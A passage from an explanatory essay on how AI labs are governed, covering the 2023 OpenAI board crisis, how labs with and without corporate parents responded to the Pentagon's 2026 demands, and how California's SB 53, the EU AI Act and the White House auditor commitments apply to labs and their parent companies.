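OpenAI's directors had the kind of power that DeepMind's founders had wanted. They ran the nonprofit that controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive, and no investor could remove them. On 17 November 2023 they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman.

Helen Toner, one of the directors, testified in 2026 that no single event had led to the decision. She described a pattern in Altman's behaviour that concerned his honesty and "his resistance of board oversight", according to CBS News. Ilya Sutskever, who was a director and OpenAI's chief scientist, confirmed writing a memo that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner had given an example two years earlier, saying that she and her fellow directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024) also reported her complaint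 that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund.

The directors had the votes to remove Altman but little other power. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. Many owned a share of OpenAI's future profits, which would have been worth much less after a mass departure. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that he never demanded Altman's return and had tried to stabilise OpenAI. He also said that Microsoft had made plans to hire Altman and other staff if necessary, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. Those plans put pressure on the directors, whatever Nadella intended, because they made the employees' threat believable.

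Altman returned after four days, and Toner, Sutskever and Tasha McCauley left the board. Sutskever had changed sides and signed a letter supporting Altman. He testified that he was trying to save the company from destruction.

Hassabis could cite Sutskever as a director who gave way under pressure. But the directors did act when they thought they had to, with serious consequences for themselves, and they lost because OpenAI could not carry on without the people who disagreed with them. They might have let the staff go and continued as a small research organisation, though few directors would choose to try this by losing nine tenths of their employees in a week. The Mendocino Voice reported that Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI employee who testified about its safety reviews, agreed in court that commercial products required a great deal of computing power but said the mission did not necessarily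 require it.

An independent DeepMind would have been in a similar position. Google trained the lab's models and paid its researchers partly in Alphabet shares. If a nine-member board had voted five to four to stop a release, Google could have offered jobs to everyone who wanted to finish the model.

People still dispute whether the directors decided better than the people with money at stake. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board afterwards, said the law firm WilmerHale had conducted a review and rejected the idea that any safety concern made Altman's removal necessary. Taylor and Summers had a new leadership to defend, while Toner and McCauley had their own decision to defend. The two sides were also partly addressing different questions, since Toner's main complaint was that the directors could not trust what Altman told them. A board in that position cannot oversee safety,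 even if every product so far has been harmless.

### Labs without a parent

If corporate parents were the main reason labs gave up their safety commitments, labs without a parent should keep theirs more often. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has a parent, and when the Pentagon demanded in 2026 that they allow any lawful use of their models, Anthropic refused and OpenAI signed. OpenAI said its safeguards were better than those in Anthropic's original contract and its limits more enforceable. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* asks why the department would have accepted from OpenAI the same restrictions it had just rejected from Anthropic.

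Anthropic's firmness had limits. In the month of its dispute with the Pentagon, it dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally. The organisers of a public statement against the company cited this decision in November, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. A careful lab that pauses alone may let less careful ones overtake it, which is a serious argument for the change. But a unilateral commitment is meant to hold even when competitors don't follow. When Anthropic made the change, it already had a trust, set up in 2023, whose members own no shares in the company and help choose its directors.

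OpenAI moved in the other direction. In September 2026 it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, so the decision delayed OpenAI by about a month. OpenAI's former technology chief had earlier accused Altman of misleading her about a safety review. The company's ownership changed between the two events, but no parent company acquired or divested it.

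| Lab | Parent | Response to the Pentagon's demand in 2026 | Another decision that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | None | Refused | Dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally |
| OpenAI | None | Accepted, with some published limits | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after safety tests |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, through Google | Google accepted, with wording that experts consider unenforceable | Google took longer over one model because of its capabilities |
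| xAI | SpaceX | Accepted | Former staff complained of neglected safety work |

Four companies are far too few to measure the effect of ownership, and they differ in many other ways. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety and hired people who shared their concerns. Musk runs both xAI and its parent. The table does rule out the simplest theory, that whether a lab gives way depends only on whether it has a parent.

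Ownership can still matter through the parent's other businesses. Google risked more than Anthropic did by refusing the Pentagon, because it could have lost cloud customers among defence contractors, who have nothing to do with DeepMind's research. A parent can also help a lab to be careful. A start-up that needs to raise $10 billion in the spring may not survive a failed launch in the winter, whereas Alphabet can pay for a late model out of its advertising revenue. Labs without a parent still face pressure from investors, customers and rivals, any of which can make them reluctant to keep an inconvenient promise.

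### Laws and outside auditors

Toner and McCauley concluded from their time at OpenAI that self-governance would not be enough, "even with every advantage", and called for regulation. Hassabis has come to want outside rules too. In July 2026, while he still ran the lab, he proposed an American watchdog that could screen the most advanced models and coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). This fits with his doubts about boards, since a watchdog would also restrain DeepMind's competitors, which a board at DeepMind could not have done. Under his plan, though, companies would at first share their models voluntarily, for up to 30 days before release.

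Some outside rules already exist. They differ in whether they apply to the lab or to its parent.

| Rule | Who has to follow it | Lab or parent? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The company that trains the model | The parent, if the lab is a division; otherwise whichever group company does the training | $1 million per violation |
| The EU's AI Act | The company that markets the model under its own name | Usually the parent | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
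| The White House commitments | The companies that signed | The parent, for Google, Meta and SpaceX | None |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53, 2025) applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. The heaviest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. A lab with $20 million in revenue therefore has these duties if its parent has $200 billion, and the parent can't avoid them by putting its researchers into a small subsidiary.

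A developer's affiliates count towards its size, but only the developer has the duties. At Meta and SpaceX, the lab is a division of the parent, so the parent is the developer. At Google, it is harder for outsiders to tell which company is the developer, because several companies in the group work on Gemini. DeepMind's British subsidiary had no computers of value on its books in 2024, so Google LLC is more likely to be the developer.

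A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and describe the internal governance that puts it into practice. If it makes an important change to the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Google can therefore still rewrite its Frontier Safety Framework, but it can no longer ignore it without breaking the law. If Pichai released a model after the company's governance function had refused to accept the risk, California's attorney general could take Google to court. The fine would be small for Alphabet, which took in $1 million about every minute and a half in 2024. Bad publicity and the disclosure of documents in court would probably worry the company more.

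SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or their superiors about a catastrophic danger, or use a contract to keep them quiet. Large developers must provide an anonymous way to report such concerns, and must pass the reports to their directors and officers every quarter. The law doesn't give employees the power to stop a release, but it would help a Californian tester whose manager had suppressed a result. It might not help a colleague in London, where California's employment law probably doesn't apply, or an engineer in another role who came across the danger.

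The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) defines the provider of a model as whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. This definition can cover a lab's parent company. Google sells Gemini under its own name, so it would be the provider even if a legally separate DeepMind had done all the work. Providers of the most capable models must test them, reduce the most serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, examine a model and, if necessary, require the provider to restrict or withdraw it. No chief executive can revoke that power, but it covers only the European market and excludes systems made solely for military use.

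The size of the fines depends heavily on which company counts as the provider. A fine of three per cent of turnover in 2024 would have been £39 million for the British subsidiary and more than $10 billion for Alphabet. In 2025 Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice, which asks companies to assign clear responsibility for these risks. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but all three still have to obey the Act.

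The newest rules are voluntary commitments made in the United States. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Google, Meta and SpaceX joined as whole companies, which puts the obligation on the people who can overrule a lab. The head of a lab could not meet it alone, and a chief executive could not blame the lab for missing it. But a company that breaks the commitment faces no legal penalty, and it may be able to comply with a team that is organizationally distant from its researchers. Google's 90 testers, for example, are already in the department that runs its lobbying.

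The audits' usefulness will depend largely on what the auditors may examine. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework could discover that a model was released without the right approval, but would not check whether the framework set its danger levels too high. The company will presumably choose and pay its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, but financial auditors work to standards that their clients did not write. The minimum standards for AI companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the companies must hire their auditors. Those standards could require a company to show its auditor every release that went ahead over a reviewer's objection, including those a chief executive personally approved.
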